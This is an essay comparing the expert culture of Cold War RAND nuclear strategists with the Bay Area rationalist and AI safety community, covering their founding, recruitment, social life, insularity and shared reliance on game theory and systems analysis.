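# The Expert Cultures of Cold War RAND and the Bay Area Rationalists

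## RAND, the Bay Area rationalists and the case for comparing them

The RAND Corporation is a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that grew out of a US Army Air Forces contract after the Second World War. In the late 1940s and 1950s its mathematicians, physicists, economists and political scientists developed much of the American theory of nuclear war. The rationalist community is a loose network of people who met through blogs and forums in the 2000s, and its largest offline centre is the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members share an interest in reasoning well and very often fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

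RAND and the Bay Area rationalists invite comparison because they took a similar stance towards outsiders. RAND's analysts were civilians who came to think that they understood nuclear war better than generals or politicians did. Leading rationalists held that they understood the danger from AI better than governments and, for a long time, better than most of the computer scientists building it. Nobody had experienced a war with nuclear weapons on both sides or a machine more capable than people at everything, so argument counted for more than usual and experience for less. RAND still exists, with about two thousand staff, but the comparison here is with the RAND of 1946 to the early 1960s, when the Air Force provided most of its funding.

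### The founding of RAND

During World War II the British and American forces put scientists to work on tactics, a practice called operational research. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2026) gives an example that explains much of the prestige these civilians later enjoyed. In 1941 British aircraft hunting submarines set their depth charges to explode at a hundred feet, the depth an average U-boat could reach after sighting the plane. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues saw from combat data that a boat that deep was almost impossible to locate, and that only boats still near the surface were worth attacking. Coastal Command reset the charges to twenty-five feet. The results were so good that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

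General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep such people after the war. A university seemed unsuitable because of the secrets involved, and civil service pay was too low. On 1 October 1945 he held a lunch meeting at Hamilton Field, an air base near San Francisco, with Donald Douglas, president of the Douglas Aircraft Company, Douglas's engineers Arthur Raymond and Frank Collbohm, and Edward Bowles, an MIT scientist who advised the War Department. Arnold had thirty million dollars left in his wartime research budget. He pledged ten million of it to Douglas for a group of civilians who would study intercontinental warfare, enough to keep them going for some years without pressure for early results. Raymond supplied the name, short for "research and development". (Arnold and Douglas were hunting and fishing friends, and Arnold's son had married Douglas's daughter.)

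By March 1946 Project RAND was running as a separate division of Douglas. The historian David Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, quotes its contract, which promised the Air Force "independent objective analyses". The first assignment was to design an artificial satellite, and according to RAND's *Our History* the analysts had three weeks to do it. American Heritage puts the staff at 150 by the autumn of 1947. Hounshell counts more than two hundred professionals within two years of the start, and both figures can be right only if RAND hired quickly that winter.

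The arrangement with Douglas did not last. The company's managers thought that housing a privileged adviser to the Air Force would hurt their chances of selling aeroplanes to the Air Force, and the researchers disliked working inside a firm that made products. RAND gives 14 May 1948 as the date it separated from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit corporation. Collbohm became its president.

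Six people recur in every account of the place:

- John Williams, an astronomer by training and RAND's fifth employee, ran the mathematics division and promoted game theory, the mathematics of choice when each party's result depends on what the others choose.
- John von Neumann, the Princeton mathematician who had founded game theory, joined as a part-time consultant in December 1947.
- Bernard Brodie, a strategist in the social science division, had written an early book on the atomic bomb and concluded in 1952 that an exchange of hydrogen bombs would be national suicide.
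- Albert Wohlstetter, a logician who had since worked in manufacturing and prefabricated housing, arrived in 1951 and led the study of where the Air Force should base its bombers.
- Herman Kahn, of the physics division, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a country could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win it.
- Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist, first came in the summer of 1958. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War.

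### The rationalist community and its borders

Unlike RAND, the rationalists were never formally founded and have no list of employees. Their closest equivalent to a founder is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build a superhuman AI and later worked on how to keep one from doing harm. In 2006 he began writing a long series of essays on probability, bias and belief. These became the core of LessWrong, the public forum he started in 2009, where members post arguments and vote on one another's.

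Much of the writing on LessWrong concerns Bayesian inference, a rule for revising the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. According to the article *Rationalist community* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the forum and the blog Slate Star Codex drew readers who had scientific and technical interests, cared about self-improvement and distrusted the academic humanities. The journalist Ellen Huet says they aim to keep their thinking unbiased "even when the conclusions are scary".

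RAND's founders would have recognised the sentiment. In September 1947 Williams brought social scientists to New York for a conference. The mathematician Warren Weaver, a RAND consultant, opened it by saying he assumed they were all "devoted to what can broadly be called the rational life", which he contrasted with ignorance and superstition. Weaver was flattering an audience that RAND hoped to recruit from, and one speech is weak evidence of a shared creed. Still, people in both places treated good reasoning as something to be devoted to, beyond its use in any one job.

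The boundaries of the rationalist community are hard to draw. Effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, is a separate movement that took shape largely around Oxford philosophers at about the time LessWrong was starting. It shares people and donors with the rationalists, but someone can give a tenth of her income to malaria charities and never read LessWrong. Critics tend to define effective altruism by its habits of thought. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) attributes to effective altruists a narrow view of human reason taken from decision theory and economics, which is very close to what critics said of RAND.

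The AI safety field, whose researchers work to prevent harm from advanced AI, overlaps only partly with the rationalists. MIRI was among the first organisations to pay anyone for such work, and many researchers arrived through LessWrong or effective altruism. Many others came from ordinary computer science and want nothing to do with either. The companies that build AI also have links to the rationalists. Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction*, an opinion column, recounts that Yudkowsky introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. The column also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writing in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about that technology. These links do not make DeepMind or OpenAI a rationalist organisation.

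RAND itself now has ties to the AI risk community. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* lists it among the Washington think tanks linked to effective altruism, and in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, its president, Jason Matheny, contrasts "existential hope" with existential risk. Anyone who compares "RAND" with "the AI risk people" therefore has to specify which decade of RAND they mean.

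### Where the picture of the "wizards" comes from

Most readers' picture of RAND in the 1950s comes, directly or indirectly, from *The Wizards of Armageddon* (Kaplan 1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of the small group who shaped American thinking on how to use the bomb. Kaplan describes analysts who tried to impose rational order on nuclear war, invented a vocabulary for doing so, and taught a generation of political and military leaders to think as they did. The American Heritage article tells the same story, but it treats a Pentagon document of early 1982 as recent and shares episodes with Kaplan's book, so the two are not independent sources. In the best of these episodes, the RAND engineer Jim Lipp laid circles of hydrogen-bomb damage over a map of Europe, found nearly two million dead in the most favourable case, almost vomited, and left the project. In another, one analyst's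 wife asks another's on the telephone what terrible thing is going on at the office. Such details come from people's memories and seldom appear in official files, which is both the appeal and the weakness of this kind of history.

RAND's strategists were already objecting to histories of their work in 1985, when The New York Review of Books printed a quarrel over *Counsels of War*, Gregg Herken's history of the nuclear experts. Wohlstetter wrote that he had counted over twenty howlers in three pages about the bomber-basing study he had led, and that game theory had played no part in the study. Lord Zuckerman, a British scientist who had reviewed the book harshly, answered that he had never heard Wohlstetter's name in many years of official work on British and NATO nuclear policy. Thomas Powers, who defended Herken, granted that the strategists had dominated public debate but thought their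 belief that they ran policy was a fantasy.

The disagreement between Herken and Zuckerman rested on different definitions of "expert". Herken applied the term to anyone who had officially advised the American government on nuclear weapons, for better or worse. Zuckerman, as Herken read him, reserved it for scientists who knew the weapons at first hand. Wohlstetter plainly qualifies under Herken's definition but may not under Zuckerman's. Whether the rationalists count as experts likewise depends on which definition is used.

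Hounshell, who worked from RAND's own archives, had a different complaint. He thought that Kaplan, Herken and the political scientist Bruce Smith had wrongly generalised from the basing study to the whole organisation. His figures support this. In the first half of 1949, the missiles, electronics and aircraft departments took 62 per cent of the research budget. Mathematics, social science and economics, where most of the famous strategists worked, together took 29 per cent, and nuclear physics took the remaining 9. The shares changed over the following decade, but much of RAND's work was always engineering.

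Hounshell also doubted an anecdote about Williams that has entered accounts of RAND's history. American Heritage credits Williams with persuading a sceptical Collbohm to admit social scientists and economists to RAND. Hounshell found no direct evidence for this, and the record suggested to him that the section concerned had included social scientists from the start.

Later writers have studied the papers more closely. David Jardini wrote a dissertation on RAND in 1996. Books followed by Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi on Kahn (2005), Ron Robin on Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter (2016) and Daniel Bessner on Hans Speier of the social science division (2018). Chalmers Johnson, in *A Litany of Horrors*, reviewed Alex Abella's popular history of RAND and found its author both dazzled by the analysts and appalled by their work.

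Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, describes two common views of the strategists, as luminaries who saved the world or as men without a moral compass. In the archives, he found RAND mathematicians and social scientists openly disagreeing about whether quantitative methods could predict international politics at all, which fits neither view. Emery also quotes a 1991 paper by Wohlstetter, now among his papers at Stanford. Wohlstetter complained that early writers had romanticised RAND's use of game theory as an arcane art that produced authoritative decisions, which he called "a vast exaggeration". He said the opposite legend followed, of "heartless scientists" whose games were leading the world to destruction. He names no book in the quoted lines, so he may or may not have had Kaplan in mind. Wohlstetter was defending his own reputation, but Hounshell's budget figures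 support his first complaint, since most of RAND did not work on game theory.

### Belfield's comparison

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, published the fullest explicit comparison in a 2022 essay. He wrote it for fellow members of the effective altruism, rationalist and AI research communities, mainly to warn them against joining an arms race because of a mistaken belief about a rival. He also quoted passages from Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* and asked readers whether any of it sounded familiar.

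Ellsberg remembered that analysts at RAND in the late 1950s were absorbed in what they saw as the most urgent problem humanity had ever faced, and felt they were literally working to save the world. They believed they knew more about the dangers than the generals, Congress or the President. They argued without courtesy. When Ellsberg, the youngest man in the room, ventured an opinion at his first meeting, Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg felt he had found a home. Nearly all the analysts were men. Belfield saw the same urgency, sense of mission, feeling of secret insight, blunt debate and lack of diversity around him. He also noted smaller similarities, such as constant talk of work, self-chosen hours, high starting salaries for some, and young people who saw no point in a pension.

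The claim that RAND researchers had a sense of mission seems well supported, though nearly all the evidence on the RAND side comes from one chapter of a memoir. Its author was writing some sixty years later and had come to regard his work there as a terrible mistake, which gave him reason to remember fervour. But Hounshell, working from the archives two decades before the memoir appeared, also wrote that many RAND researchers saw their mission as the salvation of the human race, and that the more fervent they grew about it, the more fiercely they guarded their independence.

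The sense of urgency at RAND was less uniform than Ellsberg suggests. Wohlstetter, whom younger analysts admired, told readers in 1963 to be extremely sceptical of sweeping predictions tied to a demand for urgent and sweeping action. Robert Zarate quotes the passage in his introduction to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's sympathetic collection of the Wohlstetters' writings, and presents resistance to apocalyptic thinking as the main theme of the couple's careers. Emery, citing Robin's book, reports that Wohlstetter had never really believed a Soviet nuclear attack was probable. So at least one of RAND's leading men did not share the mood that Belfield takes as typical, or did not share it in private.

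For the modern side of the comparison, Belfield relied on what he had heard from people he knew. They had said the same things about pensions and about being willing to work for nothing, and he trusted that his readers had heard them too. A participant can notice what an outsider would miss, and his unease at recognising his friends in a book about nuclear planners has some value. But he collected no figures, and he was addressing a much wider circle than the rationalists, from LessWrong regulars to engineers at AI companies.

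Belfield himself noted that many of the parallels also hold between RAND and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If all three groups share the same traits, they may be common to any small group of clever people who believe they have little time to avert a disaster. The likeness would then be real, but we would learn little from it about RAND or the rationalists in particular.

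Few other writers have compared the two groups of people. Writers usually compare the technologies or the rivalries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys this literature, in which scholars model AI competition on the nuclear arms race and patent races, or use the space race to understand the role of national prestige. Emery ends his history with lessons for designing war games today, including games about AI and future war. AlgorithmWatch's charge of narrow reason resembles the old charge against RAND, which it does not mention.

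### Epistemic communities, and the limits of the exercise

The political science term "epistemic community" can cover both a company like RAND and an internet subculture like the Bay Area rationalists. It means a network of experts whose claims bear on policy. Under the standard definition, which Peter Haas gave in 1992, members share principles, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of validity, and a policy project, and others recognise their expertise. In the same year Emanuel Adler used the idea to explain how American strategists and scientists developed nuclear arms control and carried it into government and abroad. Benjamin Wilson has since written a history of arms-control scientists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Adler's article, so the nuclear experts are now presented to AI researchers as a model as well as a warning.

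Neither group fits the definition neatly. RAND had recognition from the start through an Air Force contract, but Emery's mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about what counted as a valid result. The rationalists come closer to agreement on method, since they made method their subject. But they lacked outside recognition for years, and Yudkowsky had no degree, official post or client.

The difference in form also limits what anyone can say about "members". RAND had a payroll, departments and a president who could hire and dismiss, so a historian can establish who belonged and roughly what they worked on. Nobody can be dismissed from the rationalist community, and a person may read LessWrong for ten years, share half its opinions and reject the name. Claims about what rationalists believe are mostly based on those who write the most, much as claims about RAND have too often been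 based on Wohlstetter and Kahn. RAND's analysts also left memoranda for colleagues and a military client, many of them secret for decades, while rationalists argue in public posts, and people write differently when strangers can read their work. The fairest comparison is probably between RAND's few dozen nuclear strategists and the rationalists who have written at length about AI, which leaves out RAND's missile engineers and LessWrong's casual readers.

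A similar mood also doesn't show whether either group was right. People in both good and foolish causes have worked through the night, given up their pensions and believed they were humanity's last hope. The Manhattan Project's scientists, who had the same sense of mission as RAND's analysts, were right that an atomic bomb would work but mistakenly believed they were racing Germany to build it.

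## How members were recruited, lived and worked

### Getting into RAND

Several of RAND's early staff knew one another from the war. John Williams and the logician Olaf Helmer had both worked for the Applied Mathematics Panel, a government office in New York that did operational research. Warren Weaver, who spoke up for "the rational life" at the 1947 conference, was Williams's mentor. Charles Hitch, who ran the economics division, had spent part of the war in England assessing bomb damage. Ernst Plesset, who ran physics from about 1948, had been the only physicist at Douglas Aircraft, according to American Heritage.

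A recruit from outside this circle might get an invitation. In December 1947 Williams asked Joseph Goldsen, whom he had never met, to visit from New York for a week at RAND's expense so that they could assess each other. Goldsen did not understand why an astronomer would be working at an aircraft company, but New York was under a foot of snow, and he accepted. He talked himself hoarse over three days with Williams, Helmer, Frank Collbohm and others, then wrote a memo asking to join RAND, which he called "part solid, part liquid, and part gas". *Early RAND* (Digby 2001) reprints his recollections and dozens of others from the bulletin of RAND's alumni association.

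Some people also joined RAND without connections. Around Thanksgiving 1948, Bob Holliday's wife showed him a newspaper article about a nearby organization studying trips to the moon. Holliday, who had flown B-17 bombers, was finishing an engineering degree on a veteran's grant. He had one interview, applied nowhere else, and started in February 1949 at $285 a month. Phyllis Greifinger, a physicist, did have a connection. She joined in 1955 through a friend from graduate school, who helped her husband get a job there three years later. RAND let her choose her hours and work from home while she had children.

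By 1961 the approval of existing staff could be enough to get someone hired at RAND. When Merritt Olson came for an interview, Collbohm told him that two members of staff had found him acceptable and added, "That's good enough for me."

The government had to investigate recruits before they could see anything secret. Holliday waited for months in an office across the street from RAND, in an area officially called Pre-Clearance and nicknamed Purgatory. Others waiting there included a mathematician who had slept with his family in an old Buick until he found work, and a physicist who dangled a live crab out of a third-floor window to startle a colleague below. When RAND ran out of space for uncleared recruits, it rented more, and Greifinger worked next door to a parole officer. Holliday eventually moved across the street to an office with his name on the glass in gold letters, and he remembered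 the day with pride half a century later.

### Work and home in Santa Monica

RAND offered its researchers academic life without teaching or faculty meetings. They could read military secrets without taking orders from officers, and they flew first class between California and Washington. Daniel Ellsberg, who came straight from graduate study, started on a salary as high as his father had ever earned. When his former Harvard adviser told him bitterly that he was selling out, Ellsberg replied that he would gladly do the work for nothing.

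RAND's managers wanted the disciplines to mix. One economist believed that Williams had designed the headquarters, which opened in 1953, so that people from different departments would keep meeting. An engineer once took several colleagues to the far end of the building to meet the economists, saying that the two groups shouldn't think of each other as strangers. One economist replied that the engineers were strange even once you knew them. But the physicists worked behind an electronic door for security reasons. Many of them thought economics and social science hardly counted as science, and many people in those divisions thought the physicists were arrogant and ignorant of politics.

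Everyone seems to have admired quickness with numbers. Williams's staff once worked out how thick a coin must be to be equally likely to land on heads, tails or its edge. Williams put the problem to John von Neumann, who closed his eyes for a moment and gave the answer.

Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, has the fullest account of the mood at RAND. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, reading secret studies late into the night. The lights stayed on because people came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. Ellsberg compared joining RAND to entering a religious order, and *Commonweal* notes that he had the Jesuits in mind. He and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest members of their department, turned down a generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect it.

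Ellsberg had been pleased to hear Herman Kahn say "You're absolutely wrong," because his undergraduate friends had talked that way and he had missed it since. Others enjoyed Kahn's manner less. A colleague remembered that around 1960 Kahn made a young woman cry while she was helping him with calculations, and said he had to ask Kahn to ease off.

Ellsberg told all this decades later, as a critic. The alumni whose recollections Digby collected have the opposite bias, since people who write to an alumni bulletin generally liked the place. They remember pranks, parties, martinis and outings on Collbohm's boat. They also remember Jess Marcum, one of the best mathematicians there, who enjoyed radiation calculations as puzzles but cared very little about their purpose. A friend took him to the races one working afternoon in 1951. Marcum devised a betting system, took leave to try it in Las Vegas,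 won until the bookmakers barred him, and came back to RAND. RAND evidently accepted people who did not feel they were saving the world, although Marcum's friend insisted that he was devoted to his country's security.

In both sets of memories, much of life revolved around the organisation. When Ed Barlow, an engineer, caught polio in 1952, RAND kept paying him and installed a safe in his house so that he could work on secret papers from bed. The analysts' wives took turns giving dinners. Ellsberg recalled that over cocktails two or three men at a time would go to a corner to murmur secrets, and after the meal the wives went to the living room so that the men could talk at the table. The wives had no clearances, and Ellsberg could remember only three professional women at RAND who did. He probably forgot some, since Greifinger worked there for years on problems that she shared with the physics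 department, but he can't have been far wrong about the proportion.

Secrecy could keep family members from knowing about each other's work. Ellsberg's father had held a special clearance for work on nuclear weapons, and in 1949 he gave up the best job he had ever had because he wanted no part in the hydrogen bomb. He did not tell his son until 1978 because, he said, Ellsberg had not been cleared.

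### Getting into the Bay Area network

In the rationalists' early years, newcomers usually started by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his very long fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit these writings with their decision to enter the field. Readers could then join the arguments on LessWrong, where they could use a pseudonym and no one would ask about their degrees. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot for technical work, admitted only writers who had won "significant trust" from existing members. A professional job in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, was not enough to qualify, and the recommended way to earn trust was to post a lot of good work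 on LessWrong.

Recruitment later became much more organised, largely through effective altruism. Student groups are the usual first step. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first meeting of a revived club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students compared career plans over cheap pizza. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* notes that such groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter AI safety, but easily fall apart without strong organisers.

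80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in a working life, gives career advice. One of its advisers, Kasewa, has spoken to about 1,400 people. He asks them about their present job and how they weigh their own needs against "a yearning for impact". A promising recruit may go on to a fellowship such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs beginners with established researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

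*The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives some idea of how much each route matters. In 2023 a funder of these programmes asked 329 people to name their main influences, and counted those that people listed unprompted in their top four. University groups led with 82 people, a quarter of the total, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66, effective altruism conferences with 38, Yudkowsky's writing with 37 and LessWrong with 12. The funder had an interest in finding that its programmes worked, and it sorted the answers by hand into categories it admitted were somewhat subjective. Even so, more than twice as many people named a university group as named Yudkowsky's writing, which suggests that people who found their own way in through the essays were probably more typical of the first generation than of later ones.

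LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, also survey their readers. Most respondents are men, typically in their twenties or thirties, and computing is a very common occupation. But respondents are self-selected, and keen readers are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire. A reader in Warsaw who has never met another rationalist also counts as much as one who shares a house with six in Berkeley. The surveys therefore describe the blogs' audience and are only indirect evidence about the people who moved to California.

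Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) studied the wider network in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They first looked at who had received money from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. They then examined online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In a linked project, they asked people working on alignment what their daily work involved.

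They concluded that effective altruists, people worried about human extinction, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, had merged into one epistemic community. Its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. For instance, a forum post might draw in a student, whose own posts might later draw in others. The community had its own reading list, which included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and its own job board, run by 80,000 Hours. Most of the people it attracted had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from physics and philosophy.

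Ahmed is a critic of the field and regards much of its work as speculative, but she described most of her interviewees as very earnest. In Overthink's interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she recalled people who wore effective altruism merchandise while telling her they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. Many of them seemed to want, above all, company in which they could discuss these dangers and be taken seriously. Because the study relied on a list of grants, which leads to people who already have organisations and donors, it may make the network look tidier and more close-knit than it would to someone on its edge.

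People at the centre live very close together. A journalist writing in *Transformer* doubts that one could find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some share group houses, and some have almost no housemates, partners or online contacts outside the community. The journalist gives no figures for these generalisations, but they are hard to dismiss as an outsider's prejudice because *Transformer* gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to the field it was criticising.

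In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people there about social pressure, formally interviewing fewer than ten and chatting with about thirty more. Most had some involvement in alignment. One graduate, who had just arrived for a training programme, said his first week felt like finally coming home, which is almost exactly what Ellsberg said about RAND. Another happened to talk to an established professional, and she invited him to an after-hours office party, a kind of event he hadn't known existed. He met senior researchers there who gave him useful ideas for his work, and he wondered what he would have missed if he hadn't talked to her.

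### Trust and its price

People in both places probably grew close in much the same way. Each group chose members for an ability that it could test quickly, by posing a problem or reading an essay, and anyone who passed could assume that the others were able too. Because disaster seemed near, it made sense to save time by taking a trusted colleague's word. Long hours left little time for other friendships. Outsiders were also hard to talk to, because at RAND they had no clearance and in the Bay Area they often found the subject absurd. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had regarded alignment people with suspicion, as if they were "trying to recruit you to their religion". After a few years, a member might depend on the same small circle for work, references and friendship, and a serious disagreement could put all of them at risk.

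After vetting applicants for his new team, Dovetail, the independent researcher Alex Altair argued for hiring from within one's own circle. He said that someone he already knows can just send him a message, but a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet" and needs checking. Hiring acquaintances saves a tiny organisation significant time, and anyone who thinks superhuman AI may arrive within a few years will resent every week spent on interviews. RAND's managers also relied on personal recommendations, but RAND hired outsiders too, including a man who had read about it in the newspaper. Every recruit was then investigated by people who gave no weight to personal connections.

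Three people from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, founded a company to provide training data that would help AI replace human workers. Some effective altruists responded that safety organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. Screening candidates for shared values might catch a few such people early, but it would also tend to exclude people who think the whole enterprise is mistaken, and their objections may be the ones the organisation most needs to hear.

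The usual objection to closed hiring is that people who know one another tend to have the same ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, draws on the Ahmed study to warn of an intellectual monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer offers a possible example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts inside a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for it is misguided and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated donors. Saphra and a co-author gave a more practical explanation for why academics joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Hendrycks may be wrong about the research, but when a few people in a field train, fund and hire most of the others,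 it is hard to tell whether an idea spread because it was good or because those people liked it.

Both groups prided themselves on blunt argument, but criticising a colleague's job is harder than criticising his reasoning. One Berkeley interviewee had a friend at a leading AI company and suspected that the friend's work could have effects ranging from insignificant to the end of civilisation. He never pressed the point because it would have been unbearably awkward and he might have been wrong. Another interviewee, a young safety researcher, took great care never to ask a stupid question in case people stopped taking him seriously, though he felt this less strongly by the time the interviews were published. Ellsberg remembered no such fear at his first meeting.

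### What it cost to leave

An analyst who left RAND lost his salary. Unless his next job required a clearance, he also lost his, along with access to the documents on which much of his expertise depended. The terms of employment were narrow. In 1960 Barlow told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something more constructive. Collbohm said he was free to do so, but there would be no money to pay him. Barlow left soon afterwards.

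Many who left RAND did very well. Two men from the aircraft department went on to run Northrop and Lockheed's missile company. Kahn, who felt that Collbohm was stifling his work on civil defence, founded the Hudson Institute, and in 1970 much of the physics department left together to start a firm. Leaving could still be painful. When Goldsen took a job at Yale in 1968, he wrote that anyone who had put so much joy, blood and agony into RAND and then left "must be off his rocker". But other employers recognised his profession, and he did not rent his home from RAND.

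Leaving the rationalists is formally much easier than leaving RAND, because there is nothing to resign from. A programmer in another city who tires of LessWrong can stop reading it. Leaving gets harder as more of a person's life moves inside the community. Someone who works at an AI safety organisation, lives in a group house with colleagues and is dating one of them could lose his job, home and friends within a month of changing his mind, even if nobody wishes him harm.

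It is unclear how often this happens, but the fear of it can affect people who never leave. One man interviewed in Berkeley wanted to ask himself honestly whether effective altruism was doing more harm than good. Most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he suspected they would keep up only superficial contact if he went to work on something else. He noticed that he kept flinching from the question, and he disliked that. He had decided to make friends outside the movement first, because he thought he probably could not think clearly about the question until he had them.

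## Mathematical reasoning as the common method

For both RAND's analysts and the rationalists, thinking rationally about a hard question meant putting it into a form that allowed calculation. They listed the options, assigned numbers to the possible outcomes, and calculated which option came out best. RAND's analysts mostly did this for the Air Force, on questions about aircraft and bases, while the rationalists mostly did it for themselves, to decide what to believe and where to put their money and careers.

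### The prisoner's dilemma

The most famous problem in game theory comes from RAND. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting each other. In the version below, each cell shows your winnings in dollars, followed by the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

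If the other player cooperates, you get $3 by defecting and only $2 by cooperating. If he defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays better whatever he does, and he can reason the same way about you. Two players who follow this argument end up with $1 each when they could have had $2 each. To follow it, each player only has to know his own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Game theorists call mutual defection here a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, because neither player can do better by changing his own move alone.

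The RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, later made up the story about two suspects to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real players would learn to reach Nash's equilibrium, and they thought they had found a counterexample to the idea that it was the natural solution. Many people have since seen the game as a model of the nuclear arms race. *Nuclear Rationality* (Snow, 2025), an essay very hostile to RAND, claims that this was its original purpose, but Flood and Dresher's aim seems to have been narrower.

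In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a lopsided version of the game later called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, with payoffs in cents. William Poundstone's history of the game identifies the players as Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, the head of mathematics.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
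| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defecting is again the better move for each man whatever the other does. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that if both had defected every time, as predicted, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. Constant cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents.

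*The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford University student project that draws on Poundstone, reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Those counts agree with the earnings Roth reports. Only one combination of rounds fits both the counts and the earnings: both men cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, only Alchian defected in 18, and only Williams defected in 8.

Williams and Alchian both kept notes as they played. Williams saw early on the value of cooperating, but Alchian kept defecting because he resented getting the smaller share. When he did, Williams called him a "stinker" and punished him on the next move. They cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

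In theory the players should never have started cooperating. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both should defect in it. But if both will defect in round 100, neither loses anything by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash, who read a draft of the report, objected that the trial did not really test his theory, because a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game in which each can punish the other. He suggested changing partners and hiding the results until the end. He also thought the players had been surprisingly bad at collecting the available money: "One would have thought them more rational." Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation.

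Nash's objection was a good one, and a single pair of colleagues can't show much about people in general. A decade later, Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, described recent experiments that had found little cooperation, and attributed the conflicting results mainly to differences in technique. Still, the trial doesn't fit the picture of people at RAND believing whatever the mathematics implied. Two of RAND's mathematicians set out to challenge the theory, and the colleague who had done most to promote it cooperated more than three-quarters of the time.

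### Two studies for the Air Force

Much of RAND's advice to the Air Force relied on systems analysis, which compares whole military systems by cost and effect under stated assumptions. *Military Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1963), a RAND mathematician's survey for officers, divides the work into four stages: formulating the problem, searching for data, building a model and exploring its consequences, and interpreting the results.

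RAND's first large attempt, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson, ran from 1947 to 1950. His team tried to work out what the Air Force's next strategic bomber should be, using inputs that ranged from the location of bases to the details of aerial combat. Snow estimates that serious computers then had about a billionth of the power of a Nintendo Switch. The analysts ranked the designs by damage to aircraft and left out expected crew deaths. They concluded that the Air Force needed more low-flying propeller planes and fewer fast, high-altitude jets.

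The Air Force was appalled and rejected the advice. Officers who had flown bombers could see that the criterion left out lost crews. The recommendation may well have followed from that criterion, though Snow finds it laughable. If a lost plane counts as a cost and a lost crew does not, a large fleet of cheap, slow planes can easily look better than a small fleet of expensive, fast ones.

Albert Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases had a narrower subject and a better reception. According to RAND, questions from the Air Staff prompted the study in the summer of 1951, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952. The team finished the first phase in 1953. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), is usually called R-266.

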